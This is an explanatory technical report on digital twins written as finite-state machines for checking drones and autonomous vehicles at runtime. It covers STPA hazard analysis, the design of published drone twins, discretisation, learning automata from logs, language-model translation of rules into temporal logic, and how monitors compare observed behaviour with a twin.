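# Digital twins built as finite-state machines for checking autonomous vehicles and drones at runtime

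## What are a digital twin, a finite-state machine and a runtime compliance check?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical object, kept current with data from that object. Aerospace engineers built early ones to predict wear in airframes and engines. A twin of a drone or a self-driving vehicle can also specify what the vehicle may do and in what order. One simple way to write this specification is as a finite-state machine, a model with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. In a runtime compliance check, a program compares the vehicle's observed behaviour with the specification while the vehicle operates and treats any mismatch as a violation.

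### The digital twin

The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system. Data from the physical counterpart update the twin over time, and the twin can make predictions and inform valuable decisions. The committee took most of this definition from an earlier aerospace version and added a sentence saying that two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical is central, which had been only implicit.

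A simulation model of a quadcopter describes any quadcopter of that type. It becomes a digital twin only when data from one machine, with its own ageing battery and slightly bent rotor, adjust the model, and the model's output affects what happens to that machine.

A live telemetry display isn't a digital twin either, but for a different reason. It follows one drone faithfully, but data go only from the drone to the screen (some engineers call such a one-way copy a digital shadow). A twin also needs a return path, which can be slow, and a human can make the decisions along it. The National Academies' examples range from real-time control of an autonomous vehicle to updating an aircraft engine's twin after a flight.

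The definition doesn't require a detailed model. The committee wants the model to be fit for purpose, with a level of detail that suits the decision and the available computing power, and it includes simplified models as well as high-resolution replicas. So simplicity alone doesn't disqualify a finite-state machine with only a few states. Several experts told the committee that the field has no agreed definition, and the committee accepted that other settings may need their own.

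### The finite-state machine

Lecture slides from Brown University, which follow Lee and Seshia's textbook on embedded systems, define a finite-state machine as five things: a finite set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, an initial state, and an update function that takes the current state and input and returns the next state and output. For checking a vehicle, a slightly different layout is handier:

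M = (S, s₀, E, T)

Here S is the finite set of states and s₀ is the start state. E is the set of events, which are symbols such as "obstacle near" that a program computes from raw sensor or telemetry values. T is the set of transitions. Each transition has the form (s, e, g, s′), which means that if the machine is in state s, event e arrives and the guard condition g is true, the machine may move to state s′. For example, the guard "p₃ > 5" in University at Albany lecture slides enables a transition only when the signal p₃ is present with a value above five.

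A toy drone twin can make do with four states: Grounded (the start state), Cruising, Avoiding and Landing. Its transitions are:

- Grounded to Cruising, on "take-off command", if the battery holds more than 30% of its charge
- Cruising to Avoiding, on "obstacle near"
- Avoiding to Cruising, on "path clear", if the nearest other drone is at least 40 metres away
- Cruising or Avoiding to Landing, on "land command" or "battery low"
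- Landing to Grounded, on "touchdown"

The 40-metre figure comes from a drone design in *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023). Everything else in the toy example is illustrative.

If an event has no matching transition, the state stays the same. For example, a drone that is already landing stays in Landing when an obstacle is nearby. The check detects changes of state that no transition permits, such as a drone going from Landing straight back to Cruising. It also detects a drone going from Avoiding to Cruising while another drone is 25 metres away, because that transition exists but its guard is false.

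"Cruising" is a coarse label that covers every speed, height and heading. Researchers in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications, often use the word "state" more strictly. In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues turn the twin of an uncrewed aircraft into a finite-state machine in which a state is a complete assignment of values to all the variables at one instant. Because the number of states must be finite, they map continuous quantities, such as a sensor reading of 3.223411, to integers within a range and divide time into steps. The number of states still grows quickly. Combining 100 battery levels with 50 altitude levels gives 5,000 states, even without including speed.

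### Traces, safety and liveness

A vehicle's trace is the time-ordered sequence of events or states that an observer records from it. A short delivery flight by the toy drone might produce the trace Grounded, Cruising, Avoiding, Cruising, Landing, Grounded. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, treat a property as a set of traces, so checking a flight against a property means testing whether its trace is in that set. This is difficult because a recorded trace is always finite, while the flight could continue in any number of ways.

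This is not a serious obstacle for a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. One example is "the drone never comes within 40 metres of another drone". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, this is □(d ≥ 40), where □ means "always" and d is the distance in metres. If the true distance is 39 metres even once, the drone has violated the property, whatever it does afterwards.

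A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example "the drone eventually lands", or ◇landed, where ◇ means "eventually". No finite trace can refute this property, because the drone might still land after the trace ends. This is true even if the drone has already circled for three hours, since the formula doesn't include a battery limit.

A monitor can confirm that the landing rule is satisfied as soon as the drone touches down, but it can't confirm that the separation rule is satisfied while the drone is still flying. This is why many monitors have a third verdict, "not yet decided", beside "satisfied" and "violated". Adding a deadline makes the landing rule much easier to check. "The drone lands within 25 minutes of take-off" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the 25 minutes run out.

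### One actual flight, or every possible flight

Runtime verification checks whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor that works during operation has to process events as they arrive, using little memory and without slowing the system it checks. The monitor itself only detects violations, so a response such as braking or landing has to be engineered separately.

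Model checking happens before operation. A program examines every run that a model can make and checks whether a given property holds. With the toy drone, it could prove, for instance, that no path leads from Grounded to Landing without passing through Cruising. Huang and colleagues use this method on their aircraft twin to verify that the physical and virtual sides stay coherent when messages between them arrive late or out of order. The proof applies to the model, so it may not carry over to the real drone if the two differ.

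The work can also become enormous, because the number of states multiplies with each new variable. Leucker and Schallhart compare the computational complexity of model checking and monitoring. Model checking has to establish that one set of traces lies entirely inside another. For nondeterministic finite-state machines, which may have several possible next states, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows as a polynomial of the input's size. A monitor only has to establish that one given trace belongs to a set, a problem that is NLOGSPACE-complete, a class in which memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

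Testing and runtime verification can both exercise the real system, but testers choose their inputs beforehand, while a monitor checks the system in whatever wind, traffic and other drones it encounters. Leucker and Schallhart therefore describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished product. A monitor can detect a fault only if it occurs on the current flight, and often only once it has started, whereas a model checker can find a fault that would appear once in a million flights before the first flight.

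Runtime checking is the weaker method, but it can help where checks before operation fall short. Leucker and Schallhart list situations where this happens: a component's behaviour is only vaguely described, the operating environment can't be described precisely, or the system adapts and changes over time. They don't mention neural networks, but a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images fits the list fairly well. Its developers have the code and the learned weights but no compact description of what it will output for a plastic bag at dusk, and retraining can change that output. A model checker needs such a description, and no test set contains every scene the network might encounter. A monitor can compare the vehicle's actual movements with a separation rule without a description of how the network reached its output.

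### Two arrangements with the same name

The finite-state machine can itself be the digital twin. Iqbal and colleagues propose that a drone send a nearby drone a finite-state machine that describes its declared behaviour. The machine in their example has 23 states. The second drone compares this description with what the first drone then does.

In the other arrangement, the twin is a richer model, with its own estimates of speed, position and surroundings, and a monitor runs inside it. Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, designed a system of this kind for a small wheeled robot and tested part of it on the physical machine. In their design, before executing a driving command, the robot sends it to a twin in the cloud, along with its laser-scanner readings and speeds. Monitors in the twin check,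 among other things, that the braking distance is no longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. If the checks pass, the robot moves. Otherwise, it senses its surroundings again and computes a new command.

These monitors come from specifications in TeSSLa, a language for streams of timestamped data. They were not designed as state machines, so the system is closely related to the digital twins this report covers but is not an exact example. Betzer and colleagues note, however, that a state machine is one way to write a runtime property.

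When the finite-state machine is the twin, it serves as both a description of the vehicle and the rule for judging it. If the trace departs from the machine, either the vehicle misbehaved or the description was wrong, and engineers can't tell which from the mismatch alone. A separate monitor keeps the rule apart from the model, so engineers can tighten a safety margin without rebuilding the twin. The twin can also supply quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as braking distance, but an error in those estimates can produce a wrong verdict.

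There is also some doubt about whether a finite-state machine that one drone hands to another is a digital twin. It meets part of the National Academies definition because it mimics behaviour, supports limited prediction (which states can follow the current one), and helps the receiving drone decide whether to trust the sender. But the definition also requires a twin to be updated with data from its physical counterpart, and a file handed over once isn't updated as the sender's battery drains.

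Iqbal and colleagues define twins as abstract models fed with real-time data. *Digital Twin Design for Autonomous Drones*, a later paper by Iqbal and Buhnova, also has the sending drone update its declaration when its intended behaviour changes, which restores a live flow of data from the drone to its twin. The flow back is much weaker. The receiving drone may slow down or keep its distance, but this changes its own behaviour, not that of the drone the twin describes. The closest thing to feedback is a report to an authority, which can lower the offending drone's trust score or isolate it. Such a state machine is more like a filed flight plan or a contract than the twin of a jet engine.

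### From aerospace simulations to drone declarations

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from NASA technology roadmaps, and the idea built on work Grieves published in 2005 on managing products over their life cycle. NASA defined a digital twin as an "ultra-realistic" simulation that combines several kinds of physics with sensor updates and the history of the fleet, a definition the National Academies reprint. A state diagram with 23 boxes is much simpler than such a simulation.

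Runtime verification developed separately, out of model checking. Bartocci and colleagues recount that its researchers formed a community around a workshop that began in 2001 and became a conference in 2010.

Proposals to combine the two for drones are recent. Iqbal and Buhnova's *Model-based Approach for Building Trust in Autonomous Drones through Digital Twins* (2022) used finite-state machines and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent steps that can run in parallel) to illustrate how food-delivery drones could assess one another. The 2023 design added safety rules to the finite-state machine. In the same year, Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone argued that detecting a divergence between a twin and its real counterpart is similar enough to runtime verification that the same tools can be used with some adaptation. Their paper appears in Kamburjan and Hallerstede's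 *Preproceedings of the Workshop on Applications of Formal Methods and Digital Twins* (2023).

By 2024, few publications had described a drone's digital twin in detail. Iqbal and Buhnova searched for such work published since 2015, and only two of more than 100 publications met their criteria. One of the two, on drones that collect data in a seaport, represents its twin as a state transition diagram. Iqbal and Buhnova's own paper, like the two drone proposals before it, offers a design and a worked example but no measured detection rates. They left a realistic simulation of drones exchanging twins to future work.

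## How are safety requirements turned into a state machine?

To build their drone twin, Iqbal and colleagues analyse the hazards of drone flight, write safety requirements to rule those hazards out, and then express the requirements as the states and transitions of a finite-state machine. The design is untested, but it is a specification, so an engineer should be able to write a monitor from it.

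### Finding the unsafe commands

The hazard analysis follows STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is based on an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. While older methods such as fault tree analysis identify components that can break, STPA identifies harmful interactions, including those in which every component works as designed. For example, two drones that meet head-on can collide with both autopilots working correctly if one swerves to its left and the other to its right.

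*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes the method in four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows which parts of the system send commands to which others and what feedback they get back. Third, the analyst works out when each command would cause a hazard, which is called an "unsafe control action". Fourth, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to the hazards, such as a wrong sensor reading.

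Most of the state machine's content comes from the search for unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst can fill in a context table whose columns are variables, such as "obstacle near" or "battery low", and whose rows are the combinations of their values. In each row, the command can be unsafe in up to six ways. Petzold and von Hanxleden give a temporal-logic rule that forbids each one. The table below applies these rules to example drone commands. It uses ○ for "at the next step" and ¬ for "not", and omits the extra clauses for the first step.

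| Type | Drone example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | Accelerates with an obstacle near | □(near → ¬accelerate) |
| Missing command | Never brakes while the obstacle is near | Brake at least once before "near" ends |
| Too late | Starts braking some time after the obstacle came near | □(¬near → ○(near → brake)) |
| Too early | Cuts the motors just before touchdown | □((¬landed ∧ ○landed) → ¬cut) |
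| Applied too long | Still brakes after the obstacle has gone | □((near ∧ brake) → ○(¬near → ¬brake)) |
| Stopped too soon | Releases the brake with the obstacle still near | □((near ∧ brake) → ○(near → brake)) |

Some of these rules are stricter than they look, and others are looser. The rule against late braking allows no reaction time, because the drone has to brake in the same step in which the obstacle comes near. The rule against early motor cuts covers only the last step before touchdown, so a drone that briefly cut its motors at 30 metres and restarted them would pass unless a separate rule forbids cutting the motors in the air. Specialists also disagree about the formulas. Petzold and von Hanxleden rejected an earlier rule for late commands, by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, because it also flagged controllers that had acted on time.

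Iqbal and colleagues divide the analysis into three phases, which cover hazards, unsafe control actions, and causal factors such as lost connections or internal faults. They describe the phases in general terms and don't include a context table. Their main example of an unsafe control action is a drone that violates its minimum separation from another drone. Strictly speaking, that is a hazard, and the unsafe control actions would be the issued or missing commands that cause it, such as a missing "brake". They also point out that STPA doesn't yield the probability of a hazard, so engineers can't use it to determine which of two rules matters more.

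### From hazards to requirements

The safety requirements build on a 2018 analysis of drone safety by Plioutsias and colleagues, and some suit a state machine better than others. The clearest is a minimum separation of 40 metres from other drones. Another limits the twin to drones that weigh less than 20 kg, which needs no states because a drone's weight is fixed. A third measures how often the drone communicates when it should, as the number of communications established divided by the number of meetings. No single transition can express this ratio because it covers many meetings. The drone must also increase its distance in bad weather, but the amount is not specified.

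The emergency control system has a timing requirement with the categories "too late", "too early" and "non existent". These match three of the STPA types, but a monitor can't distinguish late from on time without a figure in seconds.

### The 23-state machine

Iqbal and colleagues describe each state, from S1 to S23, in a few sentences of prose, which also contain the conditions for leaving it.

| Part of the machine | States | Main exits |
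|---|---|---|
| Start and stop | S1 start, S4 stop | S1 to S2 when the drone switches on; S4 to S1 when the way is clear |
| Navigation | S2 trajectory planner updates, S3 flight navigation | S2 to S3 when moving forward; S3 to S5 if there is an object, otherwise to S8 |
| Obstacles | S5 object detection, S6 contingency plan, S7 lane changing | S5 to S4, S6 or S7; S6 and S7 back to S3 |
| Signal interface | S8 | To S9, S10 or S11, or back to S3 |
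| Speed | S9 speed information, S20 maintain distance, S21 keep speed, S22 accelerate, S23 decelerate | S9 to any of the other four, which return to S9 |
| Direction | S10 lane keeping, S12 right turn, S13 left turn, S14 level change | S10 to any of the other three, which return to S10 |
| Stopping | S11 stop information, S15 environmental issue, S16 brake, S17 light brake, S18 strong brake, S19 emergency brake | S11 to S15 or S16; S16 to S17, S18 or S19, which return to S16 |

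A drone that comes up behind a slower one might go from S3 through S8 and S9 to S20, where it keeps its distance, and then back to S9. If it finds an object in its way, it goes from S3 to S5 and then stops, changes lane or follows the contingency plan.

The transitions out of S5 show why it would be hard to check a flight against this machine. The drone goes to S4 and stops if an object "takes a long time to clear", and it goes to S7 and changes lane if an object is still present. An object that has been there for a long time satisfies both conditions. A finite-state machine may allow both moves, but a monitor then has to accept either one, so a drone that changes lane will pass the check even if the designers meant it to stop. The condition for the contingency plan is even stranger because, read literally, it sends the drone into S6 to avoid the obstacle when the drone no longer detects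 one.

The three grades of braking have a similar problem. None has a specified deceleration, so an observer that measures a drone slowing at 3 m/s² can't tell which state it is in. The triggers also overlap. Light braking is for traffic or other drones on the route and emergency braking is for "unanticipated events", but another drone on the route may well be an unanticipated event.

The description of S20 also replaces the 40-metre rule with "an appropriate distance". The requirement is meant to hold throughout the flight, so it belongs in a rule over all states, such as the □(d ≥ 40) of the previous section, or in the guard of every transition that could bring the drone closer to another. Restoring the number in S20 wouldn't be enough, because the machine is in one state at a time and nothing in S12 (right turn), for example, refers to separation.

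Much of this comes from a 2018 paper by Hejase and colleagues on hardware failures in cars, from which Iqbal and colleagues took the contingency and collision-avoidance actions. That is why the machine includes lanes and brakes, although a multirotor drone slows down by tilting and has no brakes like a car's. The machine has no state for take-off, landing or returning home. When a drone stops for an obstacle, it goes from S4 to S1, which the description treats as "off". That would be unsafe for a drone 50 metres up, though not for a stopped car.

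Real autopilots divide flight differently. According to *Avis* (2021), the widely used drone software ArduPilot had 25 operating modes, including take-off, landing and return home. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) gives a state machine for ArduPilot's multirotor version, with states such as Idle, Armed, Ascend, Descend and PositionHold, which is the hover that a stopped drone needs.

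### One transition with numbers in it

None of the 23 states has a time limit. To see what a usable version would need, consider the exits from S5 to S4 and S7. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone flies at 10 m/s, detects a stationary object 40 metres ahead and can brake at 5 m/s². A clock c starts at zero when the machine enters S5, and the event "object present" arrives with every sensor reading.

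- S5 to S7, on "object present", if c < 1 s and the adjacent lane is free
- S5 to S4, on "object present", if c ≥ 1 s; the speed must then fall below 0.5 m/s within 2.5 s

The two guards can't both be true, so the expected move is always clear. The drone covers 10 metres during the one-second wait and another 10 while braking, which leaves 20 metres to spare. With a three-second wait, it would cover 30 metres before braking and reach the object just as it stopped. So "a long time" has a maximum value, which depends on speed, sensor range and braking power.

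Engineers can write the deadline in metric temporal logic, which attaches time bounds to operators such as "eventually":

□(enter S4 → ◇[0, 2.5 s] speed < 0.5 m/s)

Braking from 10 m/s takes just under two seconds, and the rest of the 2.5 seconds gives the motors time to respond. The time bound makes this requirement a safety property, as with the landing deadline in the previous section.

### Generating the machine from the analysis

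Some of these faults arise because people translate the hazard analysis by hand. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) gives rules for a more systematic translation, using a train door's software controller as its example. The model must contain every internal state of the controller and every safety-critical variable from the control structure, and the safety requirements from STPA constrain its transitions. If the 23-state machine followed those rules, the distance to the nearest drone would be a declared variable, and engineers would notice a transition that did not use it.

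Petzold and von Hanxleden automate this step. Their method takes the temporal-logic rules for the unsafe control actions and generates a statechart, a state machine that can have nested and parallel states. The statechart is deterministic, so it couldn't contain the overlap in S5. It satisfies the rules by construction, but Petzold and von Hanxleden say it isn't necessarily complete and offer it as a foundation for developers.

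Before the method can be used, someone has to resolve any contradictions between unsafe control actions. For example, a context table might list braking as unsafe when another drone is close behind, and not braking as unsafe when an obstacle is close ahead. If both situations occur together, no state machine can satisfy both requirements. For simplicity, the method also assumes that the controller sends only one command at a time, but a drone often turns and slows down at the same time.

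A more basic gap is that a list of unsafe control actions mostly covers what the drone must not do, so a drone that never takes off can satisfy many of the prohibitions. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add "desired control actions" to STPA, so that the generated model also covers liveness properties.

### The 2024 design: four small machines and a header

Iqbal and Buhnova changed the structure of the twin in their 2024 design, which they synthesised from the literature. They kept two papers on drones and seven on other autonomous vehicles from their literature search. All of these papers used equations, architecture diagrams or behavioural models, except the seaport paper, which used a state diagram. To fill in what a drone's behaviour should include, Iqbal and Buhnova drew on eleven further papers that don't discuss digital twins.

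The example is a parcel drone. Its twin first lists fixed properties: a registration number, a trust score of 0.94, the battery level and the condition of the sensors. The battery level is included here even though it changes. The twin then summarises the drone's past behaviour. It gives a safety score of 93%, calculated as 1 − 4/57, because there were four events in 57 operations (two incidents, one accident and one near miss). The calculation counts no safety violations, but the twin also lists three dated violations of aviation regulations. The two entries must therefore cover different things, and the example doesn't explain the difference.

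The rest of the twin declares future behaviour, partly through metrics. For example, the drone declares that 88 of its next 100 accelerations will be smooth and that it will signal 98 of its next 100 turns correctly. Metrics like these can express what transitions can't, such as the communication ratio in the 2023 requirements, but a single rough acceleration doesn't violate them.

Four small finite-state machines replace a single 23-state machine. They cover general operation (with states such as ready, running and stop), navigation and mapping, acceleration, and turning. The acceleration machine has states for accelerating, decelerating, keeping speed, changing speed and emergency braking. The turning machine covers lane keeping, lane changes, left and right turns, and U-turns.

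Separate machines for speed and direction let a drone turn and decelerate at the same time, because each machine keeps its own current state. In the older machine, a drone was either turning or decelerating. Two machines with five states each also describe 25 combinations of speed and direction with only ten states. However, nothing connects the two machines. If a U-turn during emergency braking is dangerous, the example needs a rule that covers both machines, and it has none.

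The new diagrams name the states but don't give conditions for moving between them. The prose conditions of 2023 are gone, and no precise ones replace them. The machines also no longer cover separation. The general catalogue of safety metrics includes distance to objects in front, but the parcel drone's own twin has no declared value for it. Two papers on autonomous driving in cities inspired the new machines, which still don't include take-off or landing.

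### From continuous quantities to states

Precise guards need variables with a finite number of values, but distance, speed and time are continuous. Huang and colleagues give five guidelines for converting continuous variables into finite ones. They wrote the guidelines for model checking, but building a twin for runtime checks requires the same decisions.

**Values.** Continuous variables become integers, as in the previous section, or other symbols from a finite list. The direction of rounding matters for safety rules. If drones must stay at least 40 metres apart, a separation of 39.6 metres breaks the rule but passes when rounded to 40. Rounding distances down avoids this but causes occasional false alarms if the distance estimate is a little low.

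Engineers choose the length of the time step to suit the property. Suppose two drones must stay at least 40 metres apart, but they fly in opposite directions at 15 m/s each on parallel tracks 39 metres apart. They are closer than 40 metres for only about 0.6 seconds, so one-second steps can miss the violation.

A communication channel becomes a queue of messages. Sending adds a message to the queue, and receiving removes any message, not necessarily the oldest. The model therefore includes late and reordered messages without representing the radio link. In their aircraft model, Huang and colleagues bound the delay with a limit of three messages.

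**Uncertain outcomes.** The model replaces a random process with a guard and a set of possible results, without their probabilities. In one example, an aggressive manoeuvre by an aircraft whose structural health is 50 or lower reduces that health by either 1 or 5 points. Otherwise, it stays the same or drops by 1. A drone twin could treat wind the same way by listing the speeds that might result from light braking.

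Each transition is atomic, meaning that everything in it happens at once, and engineers decide which events to group together. Huang and colleagues treat a sensor's measurement and its transmission as a single step. Grouping "detect obstacle" with "start braking" would remove the delay that a braking deadline limits, so a twin with such a deadline has to keep the two steps separate.

Guards written as formulas also make omissions easier to find. In an early version of Huang and colleagues' model, the aircraft executed any control command it took from the queue. A model checker then produced a run in which the aircraft executed a command whose timestamp was no newer than the previous command's. The team added a guard, time(new command) > time(last command received), so the aircraft now accepts only newer commands. The original requirement was something like "use the most recent command", which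 leaves open what "recent" means and what happens to stale messages.

They advise starting with a coarse model and refining it only where the refinement affects the property. If a rule depends on whether the battery is above 30%, between 10% and 30%, or below 10%, the model may need only three battery values instead of a hundred. A coarse model suits a state machine that one drone sends to another over a radio link.

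### Learning the machine from logs

An engineer can also use an algorithm to infer the state machine from observed behaviour. In active automata learning, the algorithm sends inputs to the system and observes its responses. This is slow and expensive for a vehicle, because someone has to steer it into each situation. Passive learning uses existing logs and needs no further contact with the system, but the logs have to cover a wide range of behaviour.

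*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) applied passive learning to a simulated autopilot for the De Havilland Beaver, a small propeller aircraft. The autopilot has to bring the aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds. The traces came from simulated flights and had one sample per second. Each sample had one of three labels: requirement not satisfied, satisfied with small oscillations, or robustly satisfied.

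The algorithm can't work with raw numbers, so Ayoughi and colleagues first divide each input into ranges using decision trees, which choose cut points that separate one label from another. If the ranges are too coarse, the traces contradict each other. In one of their examples, the inputs 47 and 52 both fall into a "medium" range from 40 to 60, but they lead to different states. A deterministic machine can't contain both transitions, so the method splits the range at 48. Such splits resolved most conflicts, and the researchers discarded only 0.1% of the traces.

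The algorithm then arranges the traces as a tree, with one path for each trace, and merges compatible states that have the same label. Before merging, the tree contains only behaviour recorded in the logs. Each merge makes the model more general and can add behaviour that did not occur in any logged flight.

The size of the autopilot machines depended heavily on the choice of inputs. With pitch control, the machines had 40 states for descent and 53 for ascent, but with throttle alone they had 126 and 133. Accuracy on new simulated flights was 100% for ascent and 86.96% for descent, with only six test flights for each. For comparison, the researchers also used ranges of equal width, which gave larger and less accurate machines. The number of states for descent with pitch control rose from 40 to 59.

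A learned machine avoids the trouble with S5, since every transition has numerical ranges. But it describes what the vehicle does, not what a safety requirement obliges it to do. If the logged drones regularly passed each other at 30 metres, the machine would include that as normal, and the check would never flag it. The check would also flag a safe manoeuvre that was missing from the logs. Learning is therefore better suited to the part of a twin that describes a vehicle's usual behaviour. Engineers can then add the separation rule and others like it from the hazard analysis. Ayoughi and colleagues likewise keep the two separate, and check the learned machine against requirements that engineers supply.

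### Drafting rules with language models

Most safety requirements and traffic laws exist only as prose, and turning them into formulas by hand is slow. Researchers have tried using language models instead, measuring the results on documents rather than on vehicles. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes one such system, TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate traffic rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. This logic can express the time limits in the rules.

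In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's translations of 76 requirements for a satellite's control software with LTL formulas that experts had written by hand. When asked directly for the formulas, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 27 right. It got 67 right as part of a larger system, in which a data dictionary links engineering phrases to the software's variables and the model rewrites each requirement in a fixed template with slots for mode, condition, timing and action. Rules, rather than a language model, then convert the template into a formula. The system got 53 right without the dictionary and 41 without the templates.

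The errors resemble the faults in the 23-state drone machine. Under one requirement, a satellite must make an "immediate" switch to its star tracker (a sensor that finds the satellite's orientation from the stars) when the navigation signal has been missing for more than 12.8 seconds. An older translation tool dropped the 12.8 seconds and changed "immediate" to "eventually". The resulting formula was grammatical and looked plausible, but a satellite could have satisfied it by switching a week later.

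Laws are harder to translate into formulas than engineering requirements. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had two language models, each at two settings, draft a formula for each of 108 sections of the Virginia driving code that apply to self-driving vehicles. The sections averaged 273 words. All four drafts had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the instructions in a standard collection of short robot instructions.

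NeuroSTAR uses this disagreement to refine the drafts. It converts each draft into a finite-state machine and computes event sequences that one machine accepts and the others reject. A language model then judges whether each sequence fits the text of the law, which is easier than writing the formula. The models use these verdicts to write new drafts, and the cycle repeats until the formulas converge. They converged for 107 of the 108 sections, though one of the resulting formulas was trivially true.

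These laws had no correct answers to compare against, so human raters looked at one short violation of each remaining formula and decided whether it also broke the law. They decided that it did for 89 of the 106 formulas. A monitor built from any of the other 17 would raise at least one alarm that most raters did not consider a violation of the law. A correct formula must pass this test, but the test is fairly weak because a formula can be right about one violation and wrong about many others.

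*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models should propose specifications, formal methods should validate them, and the monitor should still be built formally. Such validation can catch a contradiction or a formula that is always true, but it is less help when the draft is consistent and too weak. Virginia's rule on giving way to emergency vehicles requires drivers to act "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Saha and colleagues present their system's translation of this rule as a good example of its work, but it renders that phrase as "eventually". On a finite trace, this means at any time before the recording ends, so a car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then pulled over would still satisfy that part of the translated rule.

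## How is the vehicle's behaviour compared with the twin?

Iqbal and colleagues describe the comparison between a drone's declared and actual behaviour only in outline. The twin broadcasts the positions it expects the drone to reach, and the drone periodically compares the positions it receives with the ones it anticipated. But they don't explain how to get from a position report to one of the 23 states, or what counts as a match. Runtime verification has methods for both, but the support for them is mostly proofs and small worked examples, which give little evidence of how well they would work on a real drone.

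### The comparison loop

A monitor for a state-machine twin repeats six steps for as long as the vehicle operates:

1. Read the newest telemetry, such as position, speed and battery level, with its timestamps.
2. Sort the readings by time, and hold recent ones back briefly in case an earlier one is still on its way.
3. Turn the numbers into events. A distance of 35 metres to a tree might become "obstacle near".
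4. Advance the machine by listing every state that the twin allows next.
5. Compare that list with what the vehicle is visibly doing.
6. Give a verdict. If at least one state on the list fits, keep the states that fit and go back to the first step. If none fits, report a violation.

When the monitor can observe everything and the machine is deterministic, comparing the vehicle's behaviour with the twin takes little more than a lookup in the list of transitions, as with the toy drone in the first section.

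Step 3 is where most of the engineering goes. A badly chosen threshold produces wrong events, and a wrong event looks just like a misbehaving vehicle. (How much sensor noise to tolerate is a question of fidelity, which has its own section.)

The monitor can't choose test inputs that would expose a difference between the vehicle and the twin. Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone, in Kamburjan and Hallerstede's workshop volume, point out that such inputs can rarely be used on a twin's physical counterpart, because they take time and money and the real system may already be damaged. If no obstacle appears during a flight, a match between the vehicle and the twin provides no evidence about the transition from Cruising to Avoiding.

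In the basic arrangement that Hallé and colleagues describe, the vehicle and the twin receive the same inputs, and a comparison procedure checks whether their outputs agree. A monitor on board can read the same sensors as the autopilot, but a second drone observing the first doesn't have access to them. If the first drone swerves, the second can't determine whether the first one's camera picked up a bird.

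The monitor can also allow some variation in the vehicle's outputs. The twin can produce a single prediction, and the monitor accepts anything close enough, for example by comparing running averages instead of individual values. Alternatively, the twin can produce every acceptable outcome, and the monitor requires an exact match with one of them. A finite-state machine suits the second option because it can list several permitted next states.

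Engineers can also compare the vehicle with the twin without running the twin. They extract conditions that hold in every run of the twin and check whether the vehicle meets them. If the vehicle breaks one, it has done something the twin could not have done with the same inputs. A vehicle that breaks none may still differ from the twin, unless the conditions capture the twin's behaviour completely. Hallé and colleagues doubt that a complete set of conditions is realistic for twins in general, but it is much easier to get for a small state machine, because the machine's transition table is already such a list.

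### Keeping every state that fits

An outside observer can rarely see a drone's internal state. Suppose a second drone can tell only whether the toy drone is on the ground, flying level or descending. Level flight fits both Cruising and Avoiding. A descent fits both Avoiding and Landing, since a drone may dodge an obstacle by dropping below it. The monitor therefore keeps a set of possible states. At each reading, it lists the states the twin allows next and removes those that don't fit the reading. The table assumes at most one transition between readings.

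| Observation | States the twin allows | States the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Grounded (start) | Grounded |
| Level | Grounded, Cruising | Cruising |
| Level | Cruising, Avoiding, Landing | Cruising, Avoiding |
| Descending | Cruising, Avoiding, Landing | Avoiding, Landing |
| On the ground | All four | Grounded |

If B is the current set and o is the new observation, the next set is

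B′ = {s′ : the twin allows s → s′ for some s in B, and s′ fits o}

and the monitor reports a violation when B′ is empty. An empty set means that no permitted run of the twin can explain the observations. This would happen if the drone went from its first level reading straight to the ground. From Cruising, the twin allows only Cruising, Avoiding and Landing, and a drone on the ground fits none of them. It may have crashed.

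The method raises no alarm if at least one permitted sequence of states could explain the vehicle's movement. For example, a drone may descend and then return to level flight. If it was landing, it broke the twin's rules, because no transition leads from Landing back to Cruising. But it may have been avoiding an obstacle, which is legitimate. The set of possible states still contains Cruising, so there is no alarm.

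In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines the verdicts by what an observer can know. "Violated" means that the rule fails in every execution compatible with the observations, and "satisfied" means that it holds in all of them. Anything else is undecided. Under these definitions, a monitor can sometimes detect a fault that no sensor measures. In one of Bollig's examples, an invisible error leads to the signal r two steps later. Error-free runs never contain r, so the first r proves that an error occurred. In another example, r is certain to follow the error but may take any number of steps, so the monitor will eventually detect the error, with no limit on the delay. No monitor can distinguish faulty runs from error-free ones if they produce the same observations forever.

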